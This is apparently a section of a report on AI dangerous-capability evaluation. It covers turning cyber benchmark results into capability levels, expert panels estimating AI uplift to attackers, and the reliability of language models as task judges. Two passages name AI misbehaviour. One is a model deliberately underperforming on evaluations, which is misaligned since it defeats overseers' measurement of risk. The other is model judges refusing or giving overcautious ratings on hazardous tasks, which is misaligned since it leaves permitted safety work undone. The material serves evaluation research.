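Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes how the company, which tests AI models' cyber abilities, uses task difficulty ratings to assign a model a capability level. The evaluator sorts tasks into difficulty levels, runs the model on each task several times and calculates the share of attempts that succeed at each level. This share is usually near 100% on the easy tasks and almost zero on the hardest. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which its success rate drops to a rate the evaluator chose in advance, such as 10%.

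Suppose a model gets these results:

| Difficulty level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 98% | 90% | 65% | 30% | 8% | 0% |

The model's capability is between Levels 4 and 5 with a 10% cut-off, and between Levels 3 and 4 with the 50% cut-off that Zhou and colleagues used for their ability scales.

The lower cut-off suits an attacker who can keep trying, provided the model has some chance on each task. If the model averages 10% because it always solves one task in ten and never solves the other nine, more attempts won't help. An evaluator needs each task's success rate to tell these cases apart.

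A low cut-off also makes the result very sensitive to mistakes in the difficulty ratings. Suppose a level has eight tasks. Seven are too hard for the model, but the experts overrated the difficulty of the eighth, and the model solves it every time. The model's success rate at that level is then 12.5%, which is enough to pass a low cut-off, so one misrated task has raised the model's capability level. With a 50% cut-off, it would take four such mistakes.

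So it matters who assigns the difficulty levels. Irregular says a useful evaluation needs a well-defined difficulty level, but its account of the method doesn't specify who should set it. In practice, the company scores tasks with its own system, SOLVE, which rates how hard it is to find vulnerabilities and develop working exploits for them. *Introducing SOLVE* describes the system as "not an objective score" but a framework for making a judgement. Irregular used SOLVE internally before publishing it, and according to the company's *Introducing SOLVE+*, leading AI developers have used it too. In its published results, Irregular groups tasks into easy, medium and hard.

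This kind of scoring system makes judges consider the same features of a task, which should help them agree. The company could check whether they agree by having two people score the same 30 tasks separately and publishing the weighted kappa.

SOLVE+ extends SOLVE to whole cyber operations, adding four areas of ability but still combining everything into one score. Irregular warns that this score may mislead, because two challenges with similar totals can require very different abilities, and recommends looking at the separate scores. This is good advice for alignment judges too, because a threshold may concern finding vulnerabilities or running a whole operation, and a single difficulty score doesn't indicate which one a task tests.

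### Labels based on human skill

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, labels its cyber tasks by the kind of person who could do them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses four labels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. Apprentice-level tasks typically require less than a year of experience, and expert-level tasks more than ten. AISI found that models' average success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% by the time of the report. In 2025, AISI tested the first model that could complete expert-level tasks.

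These labels probably appeal mainly because policymakers can understand them easily, but they are also easy to misread. A model that solves an expert-level task has done one thing that normally takes an expert, and it may still fail at much of that expert's regular work. Years of experience are a rough guide to skill even for people, since someone who has spent ten years testing websites may be a beginner at reverse-engineering compiled programs. A judge would want to know whether "expert" means the least experienced person who could do the task or the typical person who does it.

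AISI reports the average success rate at each level instead of choosing a single cut-off, so readers can apply their own. In its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, AISI averaged five runs for the newer models and ten for the older ones. Five runs are enough to estimate an average over many tasks, but not to judge whether a model can solve a particular task. A model that solves a task 10% of the time has a 59% chance of failing all five runs.

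### Ratings compared with measured times

Human solving times offer a partial check on difficulty ratings, but evaluators have measured them for only some tasks. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks in its narrow cyber suite. For the rest, it relies on experts' estimates, which it says could be too high or too low. *Think Fast* (2026) uses 127 tasks in which a model writes short computer commands. Measured times from cybersecurity professionals exist for 36 of them (28%), but these range from one second to six minutes, so they can't be used to check an estimate of ten hours.

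Experts can underestimate how long lengthy tasks take. For *FrontierFinance* (2026), a finance professional estimated that the tasks would take 8 to 16 hours, averaging 12.5. Analysts actually took between 6.5 and 35 hours, averaging more than 18. The researchers think the professional pictured someone working efficiently in a familiar way. They also think following the study's scoring rules added work, so not all of the gap was the estimator's fault. A penetration tester who estimates times from memory could easily underestimate them too.

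According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus Research found that the best models of early 2026 could solve half of the tasks that take human experts about three hours. If every task time in such a study were too low by the same proportion as in finance, the true figure would be about 4.3 hours. The doubling time would stay the same, because every time would be multiplied by the same number. But a model could be judged to be below a threshold set in hours when it had already crossed it.

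Cybench, a public benchmark of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, gives each task a first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took in the original competition. This time has been a good guide to which tasks are hard for models. In tests by the British and American governments in late 2024, five models each reliably solved at least 11 of the 14 tasks with first solve times up to 32 minutes, and only rarely solved any of the longer ones. But first solve time is weak evidence of how long an ordinary expert would take, and a task can take a long time because it is tedious rather than difficult.

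Agreement across a whole benchmark can still leave large errors on single tasks. *BRIDGE* (2026) had a language model estimate how long Cybench tasks take people, and instructed it to treat a task's labelled difficulty as only a hint. AISI also notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people finish quickly but easily completes others that people find hard.

### The Cybench pilot

Even an accurate difficulty level doesn't show a developer how much a model would help an attacker. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked a panel that question in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. Most of the research team worked at SaferAI, which studies how to manage AI risk.

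In the scenario, a criminal group attacks a large American company. The scenario has six parts: how many groups would try, how often, the chances of success at three successive stages, and the damage. The pilot covered only the stage in which the group develops and deploys malware. The experts had to assume that the group had succeeded at the previous stage and could use all of the model's abilities.

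The researchers invited 20 people who knew about both cybersecurity and AI, from think tanks, universities, research laboratories and governments. Eleven accepted, and nine took part. Two left after an hour, and the researchers discarded the answers of two others who had misunderstood the question. That left seven people's estimates for the first two tasks and five people's for the other three. One participant also co-wrote the paper. Those who could accept payment received $200.

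The two-hour workshop took place online. The researchers split the experts into two groups, because groups of more than five tend not to make full use of everyone's opinion. They put colleagues in different groups and included people from the public and private sectors in each.

Both groups followed the IDEA protocol, a variant of the Delphi method that the OECD adapted for its computer scientists. The letters stand for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate. For each task, the steps were:

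1. Investigate. Each expert spent seven and a half minutes reading about the task, then entered a probability and a short reason in a shared spreadsheet.
2. Discuss. The group looked at one another's answers and talked about them for five minutes with a moderator.
3. Estimate. Each expert had two and a half minutes to give a revised probability.
4. Aggregate. The researchers combined the revised probabilities mathematically.

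The discussion in IDEA is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and let experts share evidence, and they don't have to reach a consensus. Murray and colleagues cite research in which this kind of discussion improved accuracy. But in the experiments on pass marks in school testing, discussion made estimates more similar but no more accurate.

The experts saw five Cybench tasks in order of first solve time. The researchers chose tasks that were mainly about attack rather than defence, were somewhat related to malware, and ranged from easy to hard. They summarised each task with a language model's help, and one of Cybench's creators reviewed the summaries. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success with a model that could solve that task but none harder.

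The experts didn't estimate the chance of success without AI. Professional forecasters in another study had put it at 25%, and the researchers gave the panel that number to start from. These are the averages of the experts' revised estimates, calculated from the individual answers in the paper's appendix:

| Hardest task the model can solve | First solve time | Group A | Group B | All experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
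| No AI model (given to the experts) | | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| Frog WAF | 330 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues concluded that the models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model that could solve nearly all of Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%. The second range describes the experts' opinions poorly, because their five final answers for the hardest task were 38%, 38%, 70%, 70% and 75%, all outside it. An average of two opposed opinions can still be a reasonable number to use in a calculation.

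The fastest team needed three times as long for Unbreakable as for Network Tools, but the experts' average estimate was no higher. One expert lowered their estimate because the longer task seemed more tedious and needed less creativity. Another suspected that the solve time was a misleading measure of difficulty.

### Two readings of the same tasks

Group A argued that many criminal groups have limited technical ability, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Its members thought the last two tasks came close to the complications of real malware development. Group B replied, in effect, that a puzzle is an isolated problem, whereas a real operation consists of many connected ones. Its members also thought that few criminals would know how to get good work out of a model. (The groups never met during the workshop, so neither had to answer the other.)

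Both groups accepted that the model had solved the task and that the task was hard. They disagreed about alignment ratings, meaning how well the task represented the ability in the scenario, and more precise success rates would not have settled that.

It isn't clear how much of the gap between the groups came from their members and how much from their discussions. Group A's members averaged 43% and Group B's 27% before discussing Network Tools, but each group had already discussed one task together. Some evidence suggests the discussions had an effect. One Group A expert moved from 40% to 55% on the fourth task after seeing colleagues' answers of 55% and 60%. One Group B expert wrote that the discussion had shifted attention from how hard a challenge was to whether it resembled a real network. Murray and colleagues point out that Group B's members agreed more closely, but the group had only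 two members for the last three tasks.

Swapping some members halfway through, or bringing everyone together at the end, would have made the result much easier to interpret.

Vague wording also caused some disagreement. Experts asked how good the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and how skilled they were at using models. They also asked whether the model solved the task once or every time, and in how many attempts. Some experts had answered on very different assumptions about these points. Several participants felt pushed to raise their estimate with each task because they knew the tasks were getting harder. Presenting the tasks in random order would have removed that pressure.

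Murray and colleagues concluded that writing more capture-the-flag tasks wouldn't close the gap between the groups, and they recommended studies that measure uplift in people. RAND, an American research institute, has since run one, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, in which participants attempted three complete attack sequences with or without AI models from 2025. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder sequences, with or without AI. Novices did somewhat better with AI on the easiest sequence. These results seem closer to Group B's view than Group A's.

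But part of Group B's argument is now weaker, because getting good results from a model no longer takes such rare skill. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that users with no cyber expertise can now solve capture-the-flag tasks that people using 2025 chatbots failed to solve in eight hours, because newer agents do the work themselves. The other part of the argument, that real operations are messier than puzzles, still holds.

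### Nine models of AI-aided attacks

The pilot covered one stage of one attack. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modeled nine whole attacks, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Each model estimates the expected yearly loss much as Anterola and colleagues do, but counts the number of attackers separately from the number of attempts each one makes. Four cybersecurity experts helped choose the scenarios, and an expert reviewed each model's figures for a world without AI.

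Recruitment was harder this time, and nine of the 43 experts the researchers approached took part. They worked on a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, which had ten quantities to estimate at five levels of AI ability. Each expert had to make 50 estimates in each of two rounds, with a workshop in between, over weeks or months. To reduce the load, the researchers skipped any step that attackers already completed at least 85% of the time. For the other eight scenarios, they used language models instead of a panel.

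Each of the 50 estimates had four parts: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. The pilot had collected only best guesses, so readers couldn't tell how sure an expert was of an estimate such as 38%. Experts now set their own range and then said how sure they were of it, a method meant to reduce overconfidence.

Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as one might expect if they knew that their colleagues disagreed. The correlation averaged 0.38, and was 0.80 for one expert and 0.08 for another. A low correlation doesn't prove that an expert is overconfident, because the dissenter may be right. But some answers were plainly careless. One expert gave a value for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the figure without AI, and another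 gave the same answer for all five levels.

The experts agreed more on probabilities than on quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. This contrast may exist only because probabilities can't go above 1.

The weakest link is between the benchmarks and the steps of an attack. The researchers reviewed more than 20 benchmarks and used two: Cybench, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report them. Neither tests the ability to deceive people, which several of the attacks depend on. The researchers still used them for the steps that require deception, assuming that ability in one area gives some indication of ability in another, and they list this as a limitation. An alignment judge would surely have said that a cryptography puzzle is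 not relevant to writing a convincing email.

BountyBench also lacks solve times. The researchers had language models rank its tasks by difficulty in four ways, combined the rankings with a points system, and compared the result with one expert's ranking of some of the tasks.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the models of autumn 2025 increased the expected loss, and AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks increased it much further. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Anterola and colleagues, who built on this approach, used their own illustrative values and say that a mature version should use estimates from an IDEA panel.

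### Asking about the whole risk directly

Some researchers think this multiplication is a mistake. An organiser could instead show experts the model, along with everything known about what it can do, and ask how much extra damage it will cause in a year. The experts could then consider effects that a fixed formula leaves out, such as criminals launching more attacks if the first ones are profitable, and companies spending more on defence once they start losing money. A benchmark score also captures very little about a powerful model, and there seems little point in withholding other information from the people who have to judge it.

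The SaferAI researchers reply that narrow questions are easier to answer. Experts in their workshops said so, and older research on eliciting probabilities supports this. A broad question also lets each expert imagine a different attack, so the organiser can't tell whether two experts disagree about the risk or are thinking of different attacks. Breaking the estimate into parts also shows where the risk comes from, which a defender with a limited budget needs to know.

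Explicit numbers, whichever question produces them, also let reviewers check a risk model against actual losses, which they can't do with a prediction of "significant" uplift. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, note that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and losses don't visibly rise, reviewers know that something needs fixing.

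The SaferAI researchers say they don't know whether the gain from asking narrow questions remains after the answers are combined. Small errors in the same direction compound quickly. If experts overestimate each of ten quantities by 20%, the product is about 6.2 times the true value. The models also treat the quantities as independent, although the number of attackers and their profits affect each other. Modeling those links would require more estimates from the same experts, who are already tired.

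One weak part of the defence is the claim that consensus is easier to reach on narrow questions. If experts agree on every part but still disagree about the total, they disagree about how the parts fit together. The organiser's formula then hides this disagreement, and the result is the organiser's opinion as much as the panel's.

Halstead and Righetti (2026) tried both in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, which studied programs that spread from computer to computer and destroy data. They surveyed cybersecurity experts and forecasters with strong records, with 17 to 21 people in each wave. Respondents had to suppose a study had found that, with AI, 25% of moderately skilled hackers working alone could develop an exceptionally powerful exploit in three months. They estimated the parts of a risk model and the overall risk.

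The risk model implied that this ability would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major attack. When asked directly, the median respondent roughly tripled their probability of an attack costing at least $10 billion in 2026, and the median estimate of total expected damage rose two- to fivefold. The two methods measured slightly different things but produced estimates of similar size. The median expert, the median forecaster and the authors broadly agreed on the size of the risk but disagreed considerably about some of its components, such as states' willingness to launch such attacks. The SaferAI team found the opposite in its workshops.

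This result isn't conclusive, because medians can agree when individuals don't, and all the respondents had read an early version of the report, which could have pulled both kinds of answer toward its authors' own. But it shows that asking both questions is feasible, and the SaferAI researchers say they would like to do the same when they have the money and the experts' time. For a panel on a capability threshold, the narrow question has to come first, since the panel's job is to judge particular tasks. Adding one direct question at the end would take a few minutes, and a large gap between the two answers would be worth discussing.

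The worm study is also worth copying because it defines its level of ability as a result that a trial with real hackers could produce, so nobody has to guess what a solved puzzle implies about people.

### When models solve nearly everything

Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that the best Cybench score rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, though some of the scores behind that trend cover only part of the benchmark. Since then, Halstead and Righetti have described a dramatic improvement in exploit development in 2026, and OpenAI has placed Astra at its Critical cyber level. The 82% score is therefore best read as a lower bound for late 2026, when the leading models probably solve nearly all of Cybench.

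SaferAI had chosen Cybench partly because AI models couldn't yet solve most of it, but scores rose faster than SaferAI's risk models could be updated. The nine attack models used 55% as the state of the art, a figure from October 2025. By the time the report came out that December, the score had already reached 82%. The "saturated" case, which the researchers had included to look ahead, soon became more relevant than the state-of-the-art case.

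A correct alignment rating stays correct after a task is saturated, because the task still requires the same skills. But once every new model passes, the tasks can no longer show that a model is below the threshold, and the developer has to rely on how well they cover it. In Irregular's method, the success rate then never falls to the cut-off, so the evaluator can report only that the model is above the highest level tested. The pilot has the same limit, because its hardest task had a first solve time of five and a half hours and its experts gave no estimate for a model that can do much more.

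The possibility that models have trained on the tasks is a more serious problem for the ratings. Cybench's tasks are public, and the trend Irregular reports includes downward corrections to some older scores because models may have seen the answers. A judge who rates a task as expert-level assumes that whoever attempts it has to work out the solution, but the same task might be at the lowest level for a model that remembers it.

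Private tasks avoid most of that, but they saturate too. On Irregular's own hard tasks, models' average success rate was near zero until mid-2025 and rose to about 60% by late autumn.

Judgments about what a solved task implies go out of date even faster than judgments about difficulty, because they depend on what attackers and defenders are doing at the time. One expert in the pilot gave a low estimate for the easiest task partly because models could already solve such tasks and no effect was visible in the real world. That argument was sensible in early 2025, but the same expert might now reach a different answer from the same evidence. Similarly, Halstead and Righetti's median expert expected AI to reach the exploit ability in 2031 and their median forecaster in 2029, and Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates too late. An organiser who reuses a panel's ratings can therefore keep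 those of what a task requires for as long as the task stays secret, but should date the estimates of what a solution implies and question experts again after each large jump in ability.

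## Language models as alignment judges

SaferAI's ransomware panel took weeks or months to estimate the quantities for a single scenario, and the researchers used language models for the other eight. An organiser with few qualified judges might want to do the same, because a model can rate hundreds of tasks overnight and repeating the exercise costs little. Models seem able to take over some of a panel's work, but most studies so far tested something easier than deciding whether a task demands the ability that a threshold describes.

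### What Scalable Delphi correlated

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) ran the Delphi method with language models in every role, including the mediator who summarises answers between rounds. Each panel had five members, all played by the same model with different personas, such as a malware analyst or a former intelligence officer.

Estimates from the main models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, correlated at 0.91 to 0.98 with real results on three cyber benchmarks. Lorenz and Fritz held back one result at a time and asked the panel to estimate it. For Cybench, they removed the overall success rate of one of 20 AI agents and showed the panel the other 19 rates, with a short description of every agent. They repeated this for all 20 agents, then correlated the estimates with the true rates. They used the same method for CyberGym, with 23 agents. For BountyBench, the panel estimated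 one agent's success rate at detecting, exploiting or patching vulnerabilities.

| Benchmark | Correlation, GPT-5.1 | Correlation, Opus 4.1 | Average error of the two panels, in percentage points | Average error from guessing the mean of the other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97 | 0.95 | 5.7 and 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97 | 0.98 | 4.5 and 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91 | 0.93 | 5.6 and 4.9 | 16.7 |

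These predictions are good, but they are about agents rather than tasks, and the models relied mostly on recognising the agents' names. On Cybench, the correlation was -0.22 when Lorenz and Fritz hid the names and the benchmark, and 0.97 when they showed both. One panelist explained its estimate for GPT-4o by ranking it below two Claude models and above o3-mini. This is a sensible way to estimate a missing score, but it doesn't require reading the tasks.

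The BountyBench correlation is also inflated because every agent is much better at patching vulnerabilities than at detecting them. Guessing the average for each kind of work gives a correlation of 0.79, while the panels' correlation averaged only 0.71 within one kind of work. The panels answered these questions once, without discussion, so the results are not evidence that the Delphi rounds help.

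The largest error on CyberGym occurred when the missing agent had outperformed every agent shown to the panel. A new model near a capability threshold will often do the same, and its developer can measure its performance by running it.

### The comparison with human experts

Lorenz and Fritz also put the questions from three human studies to panels of five. One was the Cybench pilot, in which Group A had given higher estimates than Group B. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by 5.0 percentage points on average, which Lorenz and Fritz count as close agreement with experts. But the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6 points on average, so GPT-5.1's estimates were at least 11.6 points from Group B's on average. Its estimates were in line with Group A's position in the groups' dispute about how well the tasks represent the ability, but RAND's later trial seemed to support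 Group B's.

Both models gave a 51% to 61% chance of success for Unbreakable, while the human groups gave 30% and 39%. Some of the human experts had called the task's long solve time misleading, and Lorenz and Fritz suggest that this inflated time may explain the gap. If so, the humans noticed a problem with the task that the models' estimates didn't account for, and noticing such problems is a large part of an alignment judge's job.

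The ransomware study shows how members of a model panel can make the same mistake. According to its briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay an average of $550,000. The human experts started from $550,000. In both model panels, four of the five members multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, all ten models started within 6% of $550,000.

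Discussion made the original error worse. One Opus panelist had read the question correctly and answered $575,000. After seeing that the others' answers were much lower, it cut its own to $275,000 because it was an outlier.

The personas added little variety. On the ransomware questions, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points before discussion and 0.5 after it, while the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8 points before and 4.4 after. So the choice of model matters more than the choice of personas, and an organiser who wants to know how uncertain the estimates are should look at the first round and at the differences between models. The differences between models can be very large. One question asked how many criminal groups would attack if they had the most capable AI, compared with 10 without it. The median answer was 30 for the human panel,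 27 for GPT-5.1 and 175 for Opus 4.1.

### Rating the content of a test

*Are LLMs better expert judges?* tested models on a task much closer to an alignment judge's. Eleven models each rated, many times, how relevant the items of a psychological test were, and the study treated each model's repeated ratings as a panel. It compared these panels with human panels of psychology students and academic experts, and included control items that didn't belong in the test. Four of the model panels, including those from GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, agreed almost perfectly and identified the irrelevant items more accurately than the human panels did.

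This is good evidence that models can screen out irrelevant items, at least when those items are as far from the subject as these were. In the clock example, such a model would surely reject Task E, which involves estimating a clock's age from its dial, but it might still place Task A at Level 2 instead of Level 1. A harder and more useful check would include relevant tasks that fall just below the threshold.

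Milano and colleagues used embeddings rather than asking their models for ratings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model calculates for a sentence, and sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. They used the embeddings to predict which of five personality traits each item measured, and compared the results with the CVRs from their ten graduate students. The students did better than the models on 50 items that described behaviour, but worse on 44 items built from short descriptions such as "talkative". One would expect this from a method that relies on wording, because behaviour can reveal a trait without naming it. Embeddings could help sort tasks by topic, but they are a poor guide to difficulty level because an easy hacking puzzle and a very hard one may use much the same words.

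### Invented experts and real CVRs

Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, calculated CVRs without human judges. They studied rubrics, the lists of weighted criteria that graders use to score an AI system's answers. For each task, GPT-5.5 generated one-line profiles of five invented experts from the instructions. For a task about emergency heart care, the experts were a paramedic, a cardiologist, a medical director, a compliance officer and a records auditor. The researchers then counted how many of the five invented experts called each criterion essential and put the number into Lawshe's formula.

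Their abstract reports that 10 of 48 rubrics written by human experts put more weight on criteria that "an expert panel judged less essential". That panel consisted of invented experts, all personas of GPT-5.5. The researchers found only that the human experts and the personas disagreed about which criteria matter, and they had no human panel to judge which side was right. A reader who saw only the abstract would probably conclude that the human experts were wrong.

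When Aich and colleagues deliberately spoiled half of a rubric's criteria, for example by making them easy to game, the average CVR fell sharply, so the method can detect serious damage. This doesn't show that a CVR of 0.6 from five personas is comparable with one from five cardiologists, although the formula treats them the same.

### Why the binomial test fails

The minimum CVRs assume that judges vote independently. Model judges tend to make the same mistakes, and an organiser can estimate how much this reduces the evidence:

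effective votes = n / (1 + (n - 1) × r)

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.391 among nine models, which makes them worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. More judges of the same kind would hardly help, because with that correlation the formula never goes above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

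*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result, in which ten models were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. Choosing models from different families or changing the prompt style did not remove the shared errors.

Suppose ten model judges know nothing about the tasks. On a fifth of the tasks they all give the same answer, decided by one coin toss, and on the rest they toss separate coins. The correlation between their votes is 0.2, about the same as in the ten-model study. The probability of nine or more "essential" votes is then

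0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.011 = 0.109

or 11%, ten times the figure for independent judges. Even a unanimous vote comes up 10% of the time, so no result from this panel could meet the usual 5% standard. Five personas on one model are likely to be more dependent still. If they always agreed, a coin toss would give them a perfect CVR of +1 half the time.

These correlations come from questions with known answers or preferences, so they may differ for alignment ratings. Human experts also share errors, but an organiser can choose experts who trained and worked in different places, and has much less control over what models have in common.

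Counting a language model as an extra judge can also let a task pass that would otherwise fail. *Development and Validation of a Faculty Artificial Intelligence Literacy and Competency (FALCON-AI)* (2026) supplemented four experts' ratings of a questionnaire with a language model's, noting that many earlier studies had used five experts. Under the usual minimum, four unanimous votes are too few to accept an item but five are enough, so a model's approval, counted as the fifth vote, lets the item pass. That vote adds almost no evidence if the model would have approved nearly any item.

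The same researchers withheld the items from their experts until the interviews, partly to stop them from using AI tools to prepare their feedback. Other organisers should consider doing the same, because experts who all consult the same chatbot no longer give independent judgements.

### Repeatable ratings can still be wrong

Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *AgentStripes*, had language models judge how well-engineered 30 publicly available AI agents were. Three judges rated up to 40 capabilities of each agent from 0 to 3, working from a limited extract of its code and documentation, and fixed rules turned the ratings into an overall level. The researchers then repeated the exercise with new panels. Some saw the same extracts, and others mostly saw different ones:

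| Agreement between panels | Same evidence | Evidence changed |
|---|---|---|
| Identical rating | 90.9% | 84.1% |
| Ratings within one point | 100% | 99.8% |
| Same overall level | 27 of 30 agents | 11 of 22 agents |
| Kappa for the overall level | 0.79 | 0.09 |

The within-one figure is almost uninformative here because 95% of the original ratings were 1, 2 or 3. A judge who always answered 2 without reading anything would have been within one point 95% of the time.

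The judges' ratings of each capability barely moved when the evidence changed, but the agents' levels agreed no better than chance. The agreement percentages for ratings cover only capabilities that both panels rated, so they leave out abstentions. Judges abstained when the file they needed wasn't in the extract, and one missing rating could decide an agent's level. An organiser who uses model judges therefore has to fix exactly what they see, such as the task's files and scoring rule, and count abstentions as disagreements.

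None of these figures shows that the ratings were correct, because the study had no human raters and all the judges came from one model family. A model that misunderstands a line of code will probably misunderstand it again on the next run, so its ratings can agree across runs and still be wrong. The judges had to support their ratings with quotations, and a program confirmed that 99% of the quotations appeared in the files, but nobody checked whether the quotations supported the ratings.

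### Dangerous tasks, practical knowledge and related models

None of these studies asked models to rate restricted weapons tasks. The closest material was Lorenz and Fritz's questions about malware and ransomware, which the models answered. A model may refuse to rate more hazardous tasks. Refusals would probably be most common on the most dangerous tasks, so an organiser who dropped the refused tasks would be left with a milder test. A model might also give a vague or overcautious rating, which would be harder to notice than a refusal.

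Models may also lack knowledge that practitioners have never written down. An experienced clock repairer can feel when a mainspring is about to slip, and a manual may not mention it. An uplift threshold often depends on this kind of knowledge, because a novice who follows the written instructions gets stuck without it. If the judge and the model under test learned from the same manuals, they are likely to miss the same step, and the judge would then approve tasks that leave out the hardest part of the work. Adding more model judges wouldn't reveal the omission, but one person who had done the job might notice it.

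The best available judge may also belong to the model family that the developer is evaluating. It could rate tasks as easy because it can solve them, though GPT-4o showed little overall sign of this when it rated ordinary questions on the general demand scales. The problem is more serious if the developer suspects a model of deliberately underperforming, since it would make no sense to let that model, or a closely related one, help decide which tasks count.

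Using another company's model avoids this but normally means sending that company secret tasks. An open-weight model seems the better choice because the developer can run it on its own computers. In Lorenz and Fritz's benchmark tests, two open-weight models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, did about as well as GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1.

### Models first, experts second

*AI Augmented Content Validation in Behavioral Research* (2026) presents a rating system called RATER as a way to augment the usual validation process, and the study of eleven models also recommends using model ratings to complement human ones. The obvious design for a threshold panel is to have models rate every task and experts check a sample.

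Checking a random sample works well for showing that errors are uncommon. Suppose a model rates 400 tasks and experts find nothing wrong with 40 chosen at random. The organiser can then be 95% confident that the model has misrated no more than about 7% of the 400, but that could still be 28 tasks. Those errors may also be concentrated in one area. If the model misjudges all eight tasks about one laboratory step, there is a 43% chance that the sample includes none of them. If that step is one of several routes to the threshold, the organiser could be falsely reassured.

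Experts should therefore check some tasks from every route, and a larger share of those the model rejected, since nobody will otherwise look at those again. They should also review every task on which models disagree. Random checks are still necessary, because models that share errors will often agree on a wrong judgment.

The experts also need to rate their sample before they see the model's answers. *Synthetic Content Validation of Pediatric Trust Instruments Using Persona-Driven Large Language Models* (Boone, Loban and colleagues, 2026) did this when developing questionnaires about trust between families and doctors. Human experts and three models with personas rated the items separately, and the humans never saw the models' ratings. When the researchers ran the same persona and model twice, they averaged the two results instead of counting them as two judges. The human panel or a survey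 specialist had to confirm any substantive suggestions from the models.

The two panels gave the same verdict on 89% to 100% of items, but both approved nearly every item, so they would often have agreed by chance. Kappa within the panels ranged from 0.20 to 1.00. A trial for a capability threshold would need many tasks that the experts had rejected or judged to be at the wrong level, to show whether the models would reject them too.

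Even if such a trial goes well, it seems best to leave the models' votes out of the CVR and report them beside it. If four experts and six personas of one model all call a task essential, the organiser has four expert votes and one model's opinion, so reporting ten votes out of ten would be misleading.

Models may be most useful before the experts rate anything, because an organiser could use them to test the level descriptions and instructions, then reword whatever causes confusion. Rerunning the ransomware study with GPT-5.1 took 11 minutes and cost $11, and the model panelists' reasoning showed that they had read the payment question in two ways. Some of the confusion will be unique to the models, as it was with that question, but clearer wording won't make the experts' task harder.

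## Few qualified judges and restricted tasks: what outsiders can check

Language models can reduce the number of ratings experts must make, but organisers still need some experts, and for weapons tasks the same people work on several of the projects. Nemesys Insights helped write the bacterial benchmark, took part in Amazon's study and built the rubric that Reflection used to grade plans made with its Beam model. Gary Ackerman is lead author on the benchmark papers and one of four Nemesys co-authors on the Amazon paper.

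The overlap extends to the evidence. Ackerman and colleagues cite three works as examples of the literature behind the first draft of their scheme, and Ackerman co-wrote two of them. One of those two, *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, 2015), calls estimates of how likely bioweapons are to threaten national security "fraught with uncertainty". Gupta and colleagues also cite two databases of past cases that Ackerman co-authored, one of which is closed to the public.

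The biosecurity organisation SecureBio has a similar position in biology testing. Reflection used SecureBio's virology test, its refusal test and two tasks from its ABC-Bench. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all used versions of the virology test in 2025. Two SecureBio staff also co-wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the standard for reporting such tests.

None of this is improper, since few people know both how pathogens behave in a laboratory and how attackers plan, and those who do will naturally cite one another. But when a benchmark, a set of criteria and a grading rubric all agree, readers shouldn't count them as three separate opinions.

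Experts' time is also expensive. The group sizes in the Amazon study imply about 700 plans, each graded by four to six experts. That makes between 2,800 and 4,300 sets of scores, or roughly 40 to 60 per expert. Gupta and colleagues list cost and scale among the study's limitations and suggest that AI systems could score plans first, with experts checking the results. Far more people are qualified to judge cyber tasks, but SaferAI's experience suggests that they are also hard to recruit.

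### What a shared pool does to agreement

Amazon's biological panel had twelve technical experts. If two developers each chose five biologists at random from the same pool of twelve to rate the same tasks, their panels would share at least one judge 97% of the time, and about two on average.

Suppose two five-member panels share exactly two judges, who cast the same votes on both. The panels' vote counts will have a correlation of 0.4, even if every judge decides by tossing a coin. A regulator who saw only the results might think that one panel had confirmed the other. A neutral body could prevent this by giving each judge a permanent code, so that regulators could see the overlap without learning anyone's name.

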